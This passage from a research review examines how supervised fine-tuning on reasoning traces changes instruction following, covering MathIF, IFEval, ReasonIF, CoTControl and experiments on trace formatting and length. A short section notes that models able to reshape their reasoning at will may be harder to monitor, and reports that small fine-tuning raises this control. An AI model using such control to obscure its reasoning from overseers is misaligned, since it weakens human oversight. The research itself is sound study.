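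Tang and colleagues used the parent model, which could still follow instructions, as a remedy. They gave it the user's request and the fine-tuned model's response, and had it write the final answer. Hard accuracy on MathIF rose to 45.8%, and 64.0% of the mathematical answers were correct, compared with 65.0% for the fine-tuned models alone. In the case of headings, a parent model without the habit of adding them would rewrite the numbered solution as the user wanted. The method needs no further training, but every request has to pass through two models. The results also depend on the parent model. One with 7 billion parameters often returned only the boxed answer and dropped the words or sections the user had asked for.

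### Cases where instruction following improved

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training on reasoning can also raise IFEval scores. They trained base models on four datasets of about 20,000 examples each and compared the results. The main dataset contains Qwen3-32B's correct responses to mathematics problems, each with a long reasoning trace followed by a step-by-step summary. The second contains the same responses with the traces deleted. The third pairs the same problems with human-written solutions from NuminaMath, which are short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth has long traces for Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number.

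The main training setup uses eight passes through the data. Every mathematics prompt contains the problem followed by the same instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The table shows the IFEval scores at the end of training.

| Training data | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | InternLM2.5-20B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 52.8% | 37.8% | 39.1% |
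| Long traces, Countdown | 61.3% | 52.3% | 39.6% |
| Long traces, mathematics | 68.9% | 56.6% | 46.9% |
| Step-by-step summaries only | 71.7% | 63.7% | 52.6% |

Of these datasets, the summaries are the most like "Step X" data, because one teacher wrote them all step by step under one prompt, and no user asks for another layout. Yet all three models scored higher after training on them, so uniform worked solutions don't always damage overall instruction following. The NuminaMath results also support this. Its human-written solutions did far more harm, although their layout is presumably more varied than a single teacher's. Ren and colleagues attribute the harm to the solutions' poor quality.

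Part of the improvement may come from learning to stop rather than from understanding instructions better. Before training, Qwen3-14B-Base averaged 3,700 tokens per IFEval response, which suggests that it often failed to stop. After training on the summaries, it averaged about 580. A model that stops in time will meet more word limits and end with the required phrase more often. InternLM, which already wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens before training, gained only 1.5 points.

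The long traces raised instruction-following scores for both Qwen3 models but lowered InternLM's by about four points. Changing the teacher or subject affected scores less than changing the student. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 66.0% after training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 73.7% after training on traces about programming.

### The early dip and the recovery

The scores above were measured at the end of training and would have been very different earlier. The next table shows how Qwen3-14B-Base changed during training on long mathematical traces. Figures after the first row are averages over three runs.

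| Updates | Passes through the data | IFEval | Average response length on IFEval (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64.2% | 3,700 |
| 20 | ¼ | 35.6% | 28,300 |
| 40 | ½ | 45.4% | 14,000 |
| 80 | 1 | 58.2% | 8,900 |
| 160 | 2 | 61.7% | 6,900 |
| 320 | 4 | 65.9% | 4,200 |
| 640 | 8 | 68.4% | 3,800 |

After 20 updates, the average response was close to the limit of 32,768 tokens, so many responses must have been cut off. The scoring program removes everything before the last marker that closes the reasoning trace. If the model never writes that marker, the program presumably checks the unfinished trace against the user's constraints. Much of the dip may therefore come from responses that never reached a final answer, rather than from a failure to change format. This explanation also fits the order of learning described earlier, in which the model picked up the look of long reasoning before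 it learned how to end it.

A developer who stops training early could draw the wrong conclusion. With a learning rate one fifth as high, the model scored 40.5% after one pass and 41.6% after two, both more than 20 points below its starting score.

Repetition helped more than new examples did. Ren and colleagues compared two runs with the same batch size and number of updates. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave an IFEval score of 63.4%, while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 59.8%. The advantage was larger on AIME 2024, at 61.7% against 48.0%. But too much training undid the recovery. With 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, IFEval ended at 49.5%, and the mathematics scores also fell.

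These results don't show that repetition has no harmful effect on layout. A model could score better on IFEval because it learned to finish its answers, even as its preference for headings grew stronger, as in the log-odds example.

Small models recovered less. Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended slightly below its starting scores on IFEval (33.7%, from 35.0%) and MATH500 (56.2%, from 58.9%). Its MATH500 responses grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800, while the 14-billion-parameter model's responses settled at 5,300. On one number theory problem, the small model found the right candidates early but repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

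The team compared the probabilities that both trained models assigned to the same training traces to see what the small model had failed to learn. The larger model's probabilities exceeded the small model's by the most on words such as "therefore" and "alternatively", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The small model had copied the length of the traces without learning when to conclude or try another approach.

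### Why the two studies differ

Fu and colleagues found losses in instruction following where Ren and colleagues found gains. Data quality doesn't explain the difference, because both teams used long traces from capable Qwen models and discarded wrong answers. It can explain losses in studies that train models on collections like NuminaMath.

The change in score depends more on the starting model. Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the large drop on MathIF. Its IFEval score fell from 41.1% to 29.3%, then recovered to 40.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed near 30% throughout. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 26.5% and recovered only to 42.3%. Developers therefore can't count on other models improving as the Qwen3 models did.

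This does not fully explain why Qwen2.5-7B lost half its score on MathIF but less than a point on IFEval. Training length could account for the remaining difference. Fu and colleagues report one result for each training method, and if their SFT run ended during the dip, the score might have recovered with more training.

The gap could also come from differences between the tests. MathIF adds a few words to a mathematics problem, so its prompts closely resemble the training prompts, while most IFEval prompts don't involve mathematics. As with the renamed moves in Sokoban, a model might ignore a small change to a familiar kind of prompt, such as an instruction attached to an equation, and still follow instructions about a letter or an essay. The eight models from Hugging Face fit this pattern. They scored 26% lower than their parent models on IFEval and 57% lower on MathIF, although MathIF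 also combines constraints often, which makes any weakness lower the score more.

Ren and colleagues have released their intermediate checkpoints, so anyone could run MathIF on them to test whether the recovery extends to mathematics problems. Their results are less informative about models with earlier instruction training, because they chose base models to study what a model gains from SFT separately from what it forgets. The losses of 12 to 23 points in the instruction-trained models come mostly from forgetting.

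### What an average score can hide

None of the 15 constraints in MathIF forbids numbered headings. A solution split into "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" can still count as obedient if it avoids commas, stays under 500 words and ends with the required phrase. The headings would break a rule requiring all text to be in lower case, because of the capital S, or in Chinese. The constraint closest to a ban on headings requires a set number of sections under a given label, which a model would fail if it kept its own "Step" labels.

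A failure on MathIF can also be unrelated to layout. Tang and colleagues describe a correct solution that broke the lower-case rule because it used the symbol R for a remainder.

An average score can hide a large drop in compliance with layout instructions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the prompts in a test forbid the trained layout, and training cuts compliance on those prompts from 90% to 10%. If compliance on all the other prompts rises from 60% to 65%, perhaps because the model has learned to stop in time, the overall score rises from 61.5% to about 62%. The developer sees a small improvement even though users who ask for no headings now get them nine times out of ten.

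Results for each type of constraint would show this, but they are scarce. Fu and colleagues break down their scores by the source of the problem and the number of constraints, not by the type of constraint. Ren and colleagues give a single IFEval score for each checkpoint.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measure such changes more broadly. They define forgetting as any systematic change after training that makes a model worse to use, and they measure it relative to the original model. Their tests fall into three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do, such as solving a problem. "WILL" covers its defaults, including answer length and how often it uses bullet points or tables. "HOW" covers how it carries out instructions, with separate scores for following constraints and for producing output that a program can read.

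The team applied this to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, which they trained on legal or medical data. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model looked unharmed on standard tests, and its IFEval score rose by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

Defaults changed much more than obedience did. The table gives average changes after SFT on the legal data.

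| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of bullets, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

After fine-tuning, Gemma used far less formatting by default but followed instructions almost as well as before. A large change in default layout is therefore weak evidence of format overfitting. Llama's instruction following declined more, but preference training after SFT reduced the decline from 13.5% to 1.7%.

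Thede and colleagues note that the models' ability to follow instructions about punctuation, upper and lower case, and language was largely unaffected, so the losses must be in other types of constraint. This seems to conflict with the results for the nutrition models, which almost stopped answering in the requested language. The training data may explain the difference. Half of the legal and medical mixtures consisted of general examples, whereas the nutrition models were trained on a single task in English.

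However, when the team replaced all the legal data with a general collection, instruction following became slightly worse and machine-readable output slightly better. Training with LoRA, or averaging the trained weights with the original ones, reduced forgetting but also reduced the improvement on legal tasks.

No model in these experiments was trained on reasoning traces, but the three groups match what the layout test described earlier measures: whether the model answers correctly (CAN), whether it uses headings by default (WILL), and whether it still uses them when told to write without them (HOW).

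## Long reasoning as another cause of ignored instructions

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes models follow instructions less well on MathIF. Thousands of tokens may separate the user's instruction from the final response, and this distance may make the model attend less to the instruction. If so, the problem would occur whatever the format of the training data, and training on traces in many layouts would not help.

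Distance from the instruction can't explain every unwanted heading. The Mistral model from the duck-egg example writes no separate reasoning trace and starts its output with "Step 1:". If it did the same after a request for one sentence, that request would be only a few tokens before the heading.

### How a prompt's influence fades

Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one, and its weights over those tokens add up to 1. If a model spread them evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ further tokens would receive a share of

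$$\frac{P}{P+t}.$$

A 30-token instruction would have half the attention after 30 tokens of reasoning and 1% after 3,000.

Real models don't spread attention evenly, so *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured directly how a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the model's internal states along that passage. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens into the passage and $\alpha$ was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after 1,024 tokens is about a twelfth of what it was after 16.

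The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The passages were unrelated to the prompts, whereas a reasoning trace often restates the instruction, which should slow the fading. When Xiang increased the attention to an instruction, the models followed it more often but also began to echo its wording.

### Asking a model to think first

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) tests whether reasoning itself makes models worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues ran IFEval once with the original prompts and once with a request to think through the constraints step by step before answering. Of 14 models, 13 did worse when they had to think first. Most of the drops were between 3 and 9 points, and Llama-3-8B had the largest, from 75.2% to 59.0%. Mixtral 8x7B was the exception, rising from 53.0% to 56.4%. On ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions with several interdependent constraints, every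 model did worse, though DeepSeek-V3 lost only 0.1 points.

Each model had the same weights in both runs, so any habit it had learned in training was present both times. Format overfitting alone therefore can't explain the difference.

A prompt can, however, trigger a layout that a model already knows. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which Qwen3-32B solves a geometry problem in plain prose, then uses "Step 1:" and "Step 2:" when the prompt adds "Think step by step." But most of the violations that Li and colleagues describe don't look like a trained layout. The models exceeded word limits, used capitals in lower-case tasks, and added unrequested explanations or translations.

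Some of the drop may also come from the scoring. Li and colleagues say they judged only the answer, but in one of their printed examples they marked a comma-free Italian haiku as breaking a ban on commas because the thinking before it contained commas.

To look for a cause, the team measured how much attention each model paid to the words in the prompt that stated the constraints. For each layer, they averaged this over the tokens of the answer and computed

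$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

In two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, attention to the constraints was usually lower after reasoning. On average, it fell further when reasoning had made the answer worse. Some fall is unavoidable because the reasoning adds tokens that take a share of the attention. Xiang also warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information a model takes from its prompt, since models often put a lot of weight on tokens that carry little information.

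Across models, the correlation between reasoning length and the change in IFEval compliance ranged only from −0.18 to 0.15. If distance were the whole explanation, longer reasoning should do more harm, so this result doesn't support a simple effect of length. However, differences in difficulty between prompts could hide a relationship.

Li and colleagues tried four remedies. The table gives IFEval scores in percent for five of the models.

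| Model | Direct answer | Thinking first | Corrected examples in the prompt | Model checks its answer | Model decides whether to think | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
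| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

Checking the answer in a second pass worked well for larger models on IFEval, but it lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench. When the models themselves selected whether to reason, they tended to do so even where it didn't help. The most reliable remedy was a separate classifier that predicted whether reasoning would help with a given instruction, but each model needs its own classifier.

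### Longer and shorter reasoning on MathIF

Fu and colleagues sorted the MathIF responses of three models into six groups by trace length. Compliance fell as the traces grew longer. But harder problems tend to produce longer traces, and models followed constraints more often on the easiest problems, so difficulty could explain some of this trend.

Their next experiment kept the problems the same. Whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was about to end its trace, the team inserted "Wait", which made it continue. As the number of insertions rose from two to eight, soft accuracy on the GSM8K problems fell steadily. This is the most direct evidence that extra reasoning does harm, but it comes from one small model and 90 problems. Repeated interruptions might also disturb a model in ways that ordinary long reasoning doesn't.

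They also continued the same model's training with reinforcement learning, under different caps on response length. Responses over the cap earned no reward.

| Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14% | 36.62% | 36.13% |
| Cap of 1,000 tokens | 19.05% | 39.88% | 28.73% |
| Cap of 2,000 tokens | 16.43% | 36.75% | 36.32% |
| Cap of 4,000 tokens | 16.91% | 35.87% | 40.03% |
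| Cap of 8,000 tokens | 14.29% | 34.13% | 39.82% |

Soft accuracy fell with every increase in the cap. The gap in hard accuracy between the shortest and longest caps was 20 of the 420 prompts. Each cap produced a different set of weights, so the models may differ in more than reasoning length.

Finally, Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the trace, just before the final response. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The small distilled model's hard accuracy also rose, from 17.14% to 21.66%, while its correctness fell from 31.67% to 22.38%. The trade was much worse for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose soft accuracy rose by less than a point while its correctness fell from 51.90% to 30.00%.

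Fu and colleagues take these gains as support for the distance explanation. But repeating an instruction makes it more prominent as well as closer to the response. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) placed a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" at the start of the trace, far from the final response. This raised IFEval accuracy by 3.0 to 6.7 points in four reasoning models. The start worked better than the end of the trace or points in between.

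Repeating the instruction could also overcome a trained habit. In the log-odds example, a second request that lowered the log-odds by another 5 would cut the fully trained model's chance of opening with "Step" from 88% to about 5%. An improvement after repetition is therefore consistent with either cause, long reasoning or the trained habit.

### Which constraints built-in thinking helps and hurts

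Switching Qwen3's thinking on or off allows a cleaner comparison than asking a model to reason, because the user's prompt stays the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval on five Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, and scored only the final response. Thinking lowered the share of prompts for which the response met every constraint by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Although these net changes were small, 10–20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, some in each direction.

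Senthil Kumar then sorted IFEval's 25 types of constraint by how thinking affected them in Qwen3. The table shows those that concern format.

| Group | Average change with thinking | Format constraints in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 points | Number of words, minimum number of highlighted sections |
| Precision | −8.5 points | No commas, all capitals, all lower case, quotation marks around the response, exact closing phrase, response language |
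| Neutral | +0.6 points | JSON, title, number of sections, bullets or paragraphs |

The grouping is partly circular because Senthil Kumar based it on the same Qwen3 results. But the pattern also appeared in four models from another family, Hunyuan, where thinking raised Planning scores by 10.6 to 20.1 points and lowered Precision scores by 5.3 to 9.6 points. Overall scores rose in three of those models and didn't change in the fourth, so thinking doesn't always reduce instruction following.

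IFEval does not include a ban on numbered headings. Such a ban resembles IFEval's ban on commas, because a single violation breaks it, but the constraints on sections and bullets, which are closest to it in subject, showed no consistent effect.

Much of the Precision loss was linked to the length of the final response, and the loss shrank to about 2 points among pairs of responses of similar length. A longer response gives the model more chances to break a rule against commas, however strongly the rule still influences its output. The length of the trace was only weakly related to success. For Precision constraints, longer traces went with slightly more success ($r \approx 0.18$), whereas the distance explanation predicts less.

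A model can also break an instruction even while referring to it. Qwen3-4B was prompted to write an employee evaluation rubric in which the letter "i" appears fewer than six times. It returned to the limit repeatedly in its reasoning trace and ended its response with a note giving the total as five, but the letter appeared 69 times in the response.

Senthil Kumar also copied internal states from successful runs into failed ones as the model processed the prompt, and this often restored compliance. But Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes differ only in an empty thinking block after the prompt, and later tokens can't affect a model's states at earlier ones. The copied states should therefore have been almost identical to the ones they replaced. These recoveries may mean only that tiny numerical differences can change whether a response complies, in which case some of the switches between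 pass and fail have little to do with thinking.

### Ignored instructions without a long trace

Other tasks in the same prompt can also make a model ignore a format instruction. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, appended unrelated tasks to IFEval prompts. Adding five arithmetic problems lowered compliance from 88.9% to 70.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, which writes no separate reasoning trace. Adding one problem lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance by 50 points for exact closing phrases and 44 for bullet counts. Compliance with bans on commas and on particular words hardly fell, although Mittal had only six prompts for each type of constraint. The extra tasks lengthened the responses, so the distance between the instruction and the end of the response may still have contributed to the missed closing phrases.

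A more prominent instruction with a reminder at the end brought compliance to between 90% and 100%. However, that prompt also left out IFEval's original writing task, which made the work easier. In a separate test with one to five constraints, Mittal varied only the reminder, and adding it produced an average gain of between 1.7 and 5.8 points.

Lei and colleagues found that models can ignore an instruction even when it is close to the response. They turned off thinking in six models, or set it to the minimum, and told them to give the final answer directly without reasoning. On open-ended mathematics problems, 62% of responses still contained explicit reasoning, down from 99.7% without the instruction. No long trace came before this reasoning, and the models broke the instruction in a specific way, as they would if following a habit.

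But the models may have written out their reasoning because they needed it to solve the problems. In the five models whose thinking could be switched off completely, the instruction lowered accuracy on these problems by about 15 points. On yes-or-no questions, which need less reasoning, only 0.1% of responses contained any. A test for headings should therefore forbid only the headings and allow a full solution in prose.

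### Telling the two causes apart

When a model loses track of an instruction during long reasoning, it falls back on its default layout. If it was trained on "Step X" solutions, that default is numbered headings, so a heading in the final response could come from either the long reasoning or the habit learned in fine-tuning.

The log-odds example can show how the causes combine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a request for one sentence lowers the log-odds of "Step" by 5 after a short trace but by only 1 after a long one.

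| Training on headings | Chance of "Step" after a short trace | Chance of "Step" after a long trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 12% |
| Halfway | 12% | 88% |
| Complete | 88% | 99.8% |

The half-trained model mostly follows the instruction when its traces are short, but uses headings 88% of the time when they are long. A developer who tested it only with long traces might blame training alone.

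An experiment that separates the two causes has to vary both the layout of the training solutions and the length of the reasoning. A developer could fine-tune two copies of one model on the same solutions, using numbered headings for one copy and prose of equal length for the other, and keep any reasoning traces identical. The developer would then give each copy prewritten traces of, say, 200, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens for the same problems and let it write only the final response. Prewriting the traces keeps a problem's difficulty from determining their length. The traces should all mention the layout instruction equally often.

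Some prompts should forbid headings and others should set an unrelated rule, such as no commas. If the copy trained on headings breaks mainly the heading rule, even after only 200 tokens of reasoning, and the copy trained on prose doesn't, the cause is format overfitting. If both copies break both rules more often as the traces grow, the cause is distance from the instruction or some other effect of long reasoning.

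No published result fully meets this standard. Fu and colleagues and Senthil Kumar both keep the weights fixed, but neither varies the training format. Fu and colleagues vary length in their forced-thinking experiment but don't report which constraints failed. Senthil Kumar reports results for individual constraints but compares only thinking with no thinking.

The Sokoban experiment by Lin and colleagues meets the other half of the standard, though it tested the names of moves instead of layout. The models trained on moves alone had no long reasoning separating the prompt from the answer, so that distance can't explain why, among them, only the models trained with fixed names ignored new names.

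Supervised fine-tuning on long traces changed both the format of the models' output and how much they reasoned before answering, so either change could have caused the drop on MathIF. Rerunning the fine-tuned models with short prewritten reasoning traces would show how much of the drop disappears.

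## Formatting instructions inside the reasoning trace

Most tests of reasoning models cover only the final response. But a user can also set rules for the reasoning trace, such as "reason in French", "use fewer than 100 words" or "don't number your steps". These rules matter to users who read the trace to see how the model reached its answer, pay for each token in it, or pass it to a program that needs a fixed structure. Models follow such instructions much less often in the trace than in the response.

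### What a reward for correct answers leaves out

A model usually learns to write traces through SFT on existing traces, reinforcement learning, or both. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own traces and earns a reward when an attempt succeeds. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes that Kimi K1.5, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with rewards based largely on whether a trace led to a correct answer. A trace can earn such a reward without being a valid derivation or following a user's formatting instructions.

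Let $r$ be the trace, $a$ the answer, and $R(a)$ a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training moves the parameters along the gradient of the expected reward, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(a)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(a)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r)\big)\Big].$$

The first term inside the brackets changes the trace only according to how often a given kind of trace leads to a correct answer. If numbered reasoning and plain prose succeed equally often, the expected update favours neither. Adding "don't number your steps" to the prompt doesn't change this, because a numbered trace still earns the full reward if its answer is correct. If obeying an instruction causes mistakes, as reasoning entirely in capitals might, the reward favours ignoring it.

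SFT teaches the trace's format directly, but the training examples rarely include instructions about the trace. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its dataset as the first with diverse instructions about how a model should conduct its reasoning.

### The same instruction in two places

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares how well models follow an instruction in the trace and in the response. Its test has 300 items, each a mathematics, science or common-sense question with one added instruction. The six types of instruction are to use a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a given disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capitals, and avoid commas.

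Each item has two versions of the same question. One applies the instruction to the reasoning trace. The other tells the model to write out its reasoning in the response and applies the instruction there.

Across six open models, average compliance with instructions was 15.6% in the reasoning trace and 57.3% in the response. Qwen3-235B had the highest response compliance, at 78.7%, but its trace compliance was 25.0%. No model produced a trace in JSON or entirely in capitals, although GPT-OSS-120B followed the JSON instruction in 75% of its responses. Language was the exception, and DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language.

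Even the 15.6% probably overstates how often the models followed the instructions. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 require English, which many models use by default. Kwon and colleagues also chose the word limits so that about 20% of traces would meet them without any instruction. A model that ignored every instruction could therefore score about 8%.

The models might have failed to comply because it was unclear which part of their output counted as reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tested this by using the prompt to name the markers around the trace, but it made no significant difference in the three models they tested. Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and having it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, though no model reached 45%. Part of that gain came from shorter second traces, which met the word limit more easily.

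Distance from the instruction can't explain why models comply less in the trace than in the response, because the trace is closer to the instruction. The length of the trace may still affect compliance within it. Models complied less on harder sets of questions, with an average correlation of 0.78 between accuracy and compliance, though each correlation rests on only five sets. Adjusting for trace length reduced the correlation from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1, but hardly changed it for three of the other models.

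### A habit in the first word

Some traces break an instruction with their first word. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) measured how two open reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, begin their traces. Without any instruction about the trace, the models gave "Okay" a probability of 99.89% and 99.52%, respectively. With instructions such as writing in capitals or in Spanish, the probabilities were still 99.40% and 98.48%. Most of the remaining probability went to "Alright".

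The instructions raised all openings other than these two words from less than 0.01% to 0.16% in Qwen and 0.23% in OLMo, an increase of at least 16 times, but such openings would still begin fewer than one trace in 400. One of the four instructions in this comparison asked the models to leave out a particular word, and opening with "Okay" doesn't violate it, so the other three may have had a somewhat larger effect than these averages suggest.

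This resembles the log-odds example, in which the model still responds to the instruction but the habit outweighs it. If every training trace began with "Step 1:", that heading could become the habitual opening, as "Okay" is here. The measurements don't show how the two models acquired their opening, but SFT data can easily supply one, as the teacher's traces did in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*.

### Fine-tuning on edited traces

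If models ignore instructions about the trace because training never included any, a developer can add some to the training data. Kwon and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B. They collected the model's own traces on a separate set of prompts, attached a random instruction of one of the six types to each prompt, and edited the trace to comply. They used simple rules to change letters to capitals, delete commas, wrap the text in JSON or append a disclaimer, and used GPT-4o to translate or shorten traces. Of the edited traces, 95% complied with their instruction.

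| Training of GPT-OSS-20B | Compliance in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 238 edited traces | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 953 edited traces | 0.44 | 0.68 |

After 238 examples, compliance had risen from 0 to 0.35 for the capitals instruction, from 0 to 0.14 for the disclaimer and from 0 to 0.09 for JSON. Compliance with word limits fell at first but reached 0.38 after the full set, above its starting point. Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, since the training prompts differed from the test questions.

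The training and test instructions were of the same six types, so the model might have learned only those six. Nishimura-Gasparian addressed this in an experiment published in April 2026, by training models on ReasonIF's instructions but also testing them on CoTControl, a test by Chen and colleagues with mostly different instructions, such as reasoning in lower case, leaving out a given word or repeating a given sentence. Some researchers see low scores on such tests as good news, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning at will is easier to monitor.

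Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on edited versions of their own traces. GPT-4.1 translated and shortened the traces, following the same approach as before. For the word limit, the prompt set a maximum of 70% of the trace's original length, and GPT-4.1's target was slightly lower to leave a margin.

After training on 240 examples, average compliance on CoTControl rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The GPT-OSS models gained more than the Qwen models. The largest gains were for instructions to use upper or lower case, leave out words or repeat given sentences. Compliance fell for word limits, as it had in GPT-OSS-20B after a similar amount of training, and for an instruction not to think about the question at all. Because both tests include an instruction to use capitals, Nishimura-Gasparian also calculated the average gain without it. The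 gain fell only from 5.9 to 5.0 points.

Nishimura-Gasparian argues that the ability was latent in the models, since so little training seems unlikely to teach a new skill. One pair of outputs fits this view. Asked to reason in French about a simple mathematics problem, the original GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its trace that it should use French but didn't, while the fine-tuned version reasoned in French. But over 90% of traces on CoTControl still broke their instruction, so the experiment can't show that every ability the test requires was present before fine-tuning.

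Following a formatting instruction can also keep a model from reasoning coherently in its trace. When the instruction was to write "meow" between words, the original GPT-OSS-120B wrote about doing so in its trace but never started. The fine-tuned version followed the instruction, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning. This risk should be smaller for a ban on numbered steps, because a model can still work through a problem in prose.

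### A cost to the final response

Puerto and colleagues used instructions closer to the "Step X" case. Some specified the trace's format as a bullet-point plan, a dialogue or a LaTeX document. Others specified a style, such as the voice of Albert Einstein, or a method, such as step-by-step elimination. They made 1,000 examples by having gpt-oss-120b rewrite DeepSeek-R1's traces for GSM8K problems, each to follow a randomly chosen instruction, and keeping the original final answers. A set of 2,000 examples added instructions about the final response, and a set of 3,000 also added instructions about both the trace and the response.

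The team trained LoRA adapters on these sets and tested them on IFEval, whose instructions don't overlap with those in the training data. They scored the trace and the response separately. The table gives trace compliance, then response compliance, for four Qwen3 models. The middle column uses the adapter that did best on traces during development.

| Model | Before training | One adapter, chosen for the trace | Separate adapters for trace and response |
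|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34 / 70% | 56 / 37% | 56 / 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 / 85% | 65 / 41% | 65 / 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39 / 87% | 76 / 47% | 76 / 86% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38 / 90% | 68 / 54% | 68 / 87% |

Compliance in the trace rose by 22 to 37 points, even though the test instructions were new. This is much stronger evidence of general learning than the gain on CoTControl. But a single adapter cut compliance in the response by 33 to 44 points.

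One possible reason is that every instruction in the smallest dataset concerns the trace, while the final answers are the ones DeepSeek-R1 gave before anyone added an instruction. A model trained on this dataset could learn that instructions never apply to the response, much as the Sokoban models learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. This effect should be weaker in models trained on the larger datasets.

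Puerto and colleagues avoided most of the loss with a method they call staged decoding. One adapter writes the trace, and the program then switches to another that does better on responses. On MathIF problems, this even raised Qwen3-8B's compliance in the response from 60% to 76%. But the method can lower performance on the task, so a developer who cares only about the final response has little reason to train the model to follow instructions in the trace.

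### Scores of newer models

Commercial models vary widely in how well they follow instructions in the trace. Nishimura-Gasparian cites scores of 2.6% for GPT-5, 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. In March 2026, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its traces. That figure is for traces 10,000 characters long, where GPT-5.2 also scored below 1%, so it doesn't necessarily show a decline.

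More recent statements don't include figures. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Cheng wrote in an October 2026 forum comment (*Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, and that Gemini models generally had more than OpenAI's. So training a model to reason doesn't inevitably result in weak control.

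### Fine-tuning that removes the trace

SFT can also make a model stop writing traces without being asked. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, the source of the Llama and Qwen results mentioned earlier, reports on four reasoning models trained on chemistry answers without traces. The table shows how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace after training on examples with an empty reasoning block or no block at all.

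| Model | Chemistry, empty block | Chemistry, no block | GSM8K, empty block | GSM8K, no block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 60% | above 60% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 71% | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | about 60% | 80% | 45% |

Training on examples with an empty reasoning block makes the model more likely to close its reasoning as soon as it opens it, while leaving out the block makes it more likely to start with the answer. Which does more damage depends on the model. Llama and Olmo kept more of their traces with empty blocks, but Qwen3-8B did better without them. Qwen3 already uses an empty block when a user switches thinking off, so examples with empty blocks may have taught it to behave as if thinking were always off.

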